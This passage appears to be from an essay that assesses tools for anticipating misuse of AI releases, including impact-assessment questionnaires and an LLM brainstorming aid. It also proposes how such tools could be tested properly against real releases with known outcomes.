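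These results are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show whether the report improves foresight. The participants read about risks that the software had already found, and the team measured their preferences and reasoning. It didn't measure whether participants could afterwards name more misuses, or more plausible ones, on their own. The AHA! and Farsight studies come closer to measuring this, but they concern harms in general, and a person can become much better at spotting biased or mistaken answers without considering malicious use.

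Plain questionnaires may help too. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams completed one of three existing impact assessments for an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version interviewed job candidates. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms. Because the chatbot did not exist, the study could not test whether the teams had foreseen the harms it would cause. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) uses a language model to propose one risk at a time and label it with one of six categories, including "Malicious Uses". The label at least reminds a group that malicious use is a category of risk, and does so more clearly than the NeurIPS checklist.

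A proper test of any of these tools would need real releases with known outcomes. Two groups of developers could read the documents that a maker had before publishing, with only one group using the tool, and the test would count how many of the later misuses each group named. The scoring should reward naming a kind of reuser with a plausible aim, and it should penalise long lists so that a tool can't score well by suggesting everything. People would have to do the scoring, because Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues found in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) that language models disagreed strongly with one another when they rated the misuse potential of research.

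Choosing the cases would also be difficult. A language model trained on accounts of Stable Diffusion's history will list sexual deepfakes as a risk without any foresight, and so will most developers. The study would therefore need releases so recent that the participants did not know the outcomes and the tool's model had not been trained on them. The researchers would then have to wait, perhaps for years, to learn which predictions came true.
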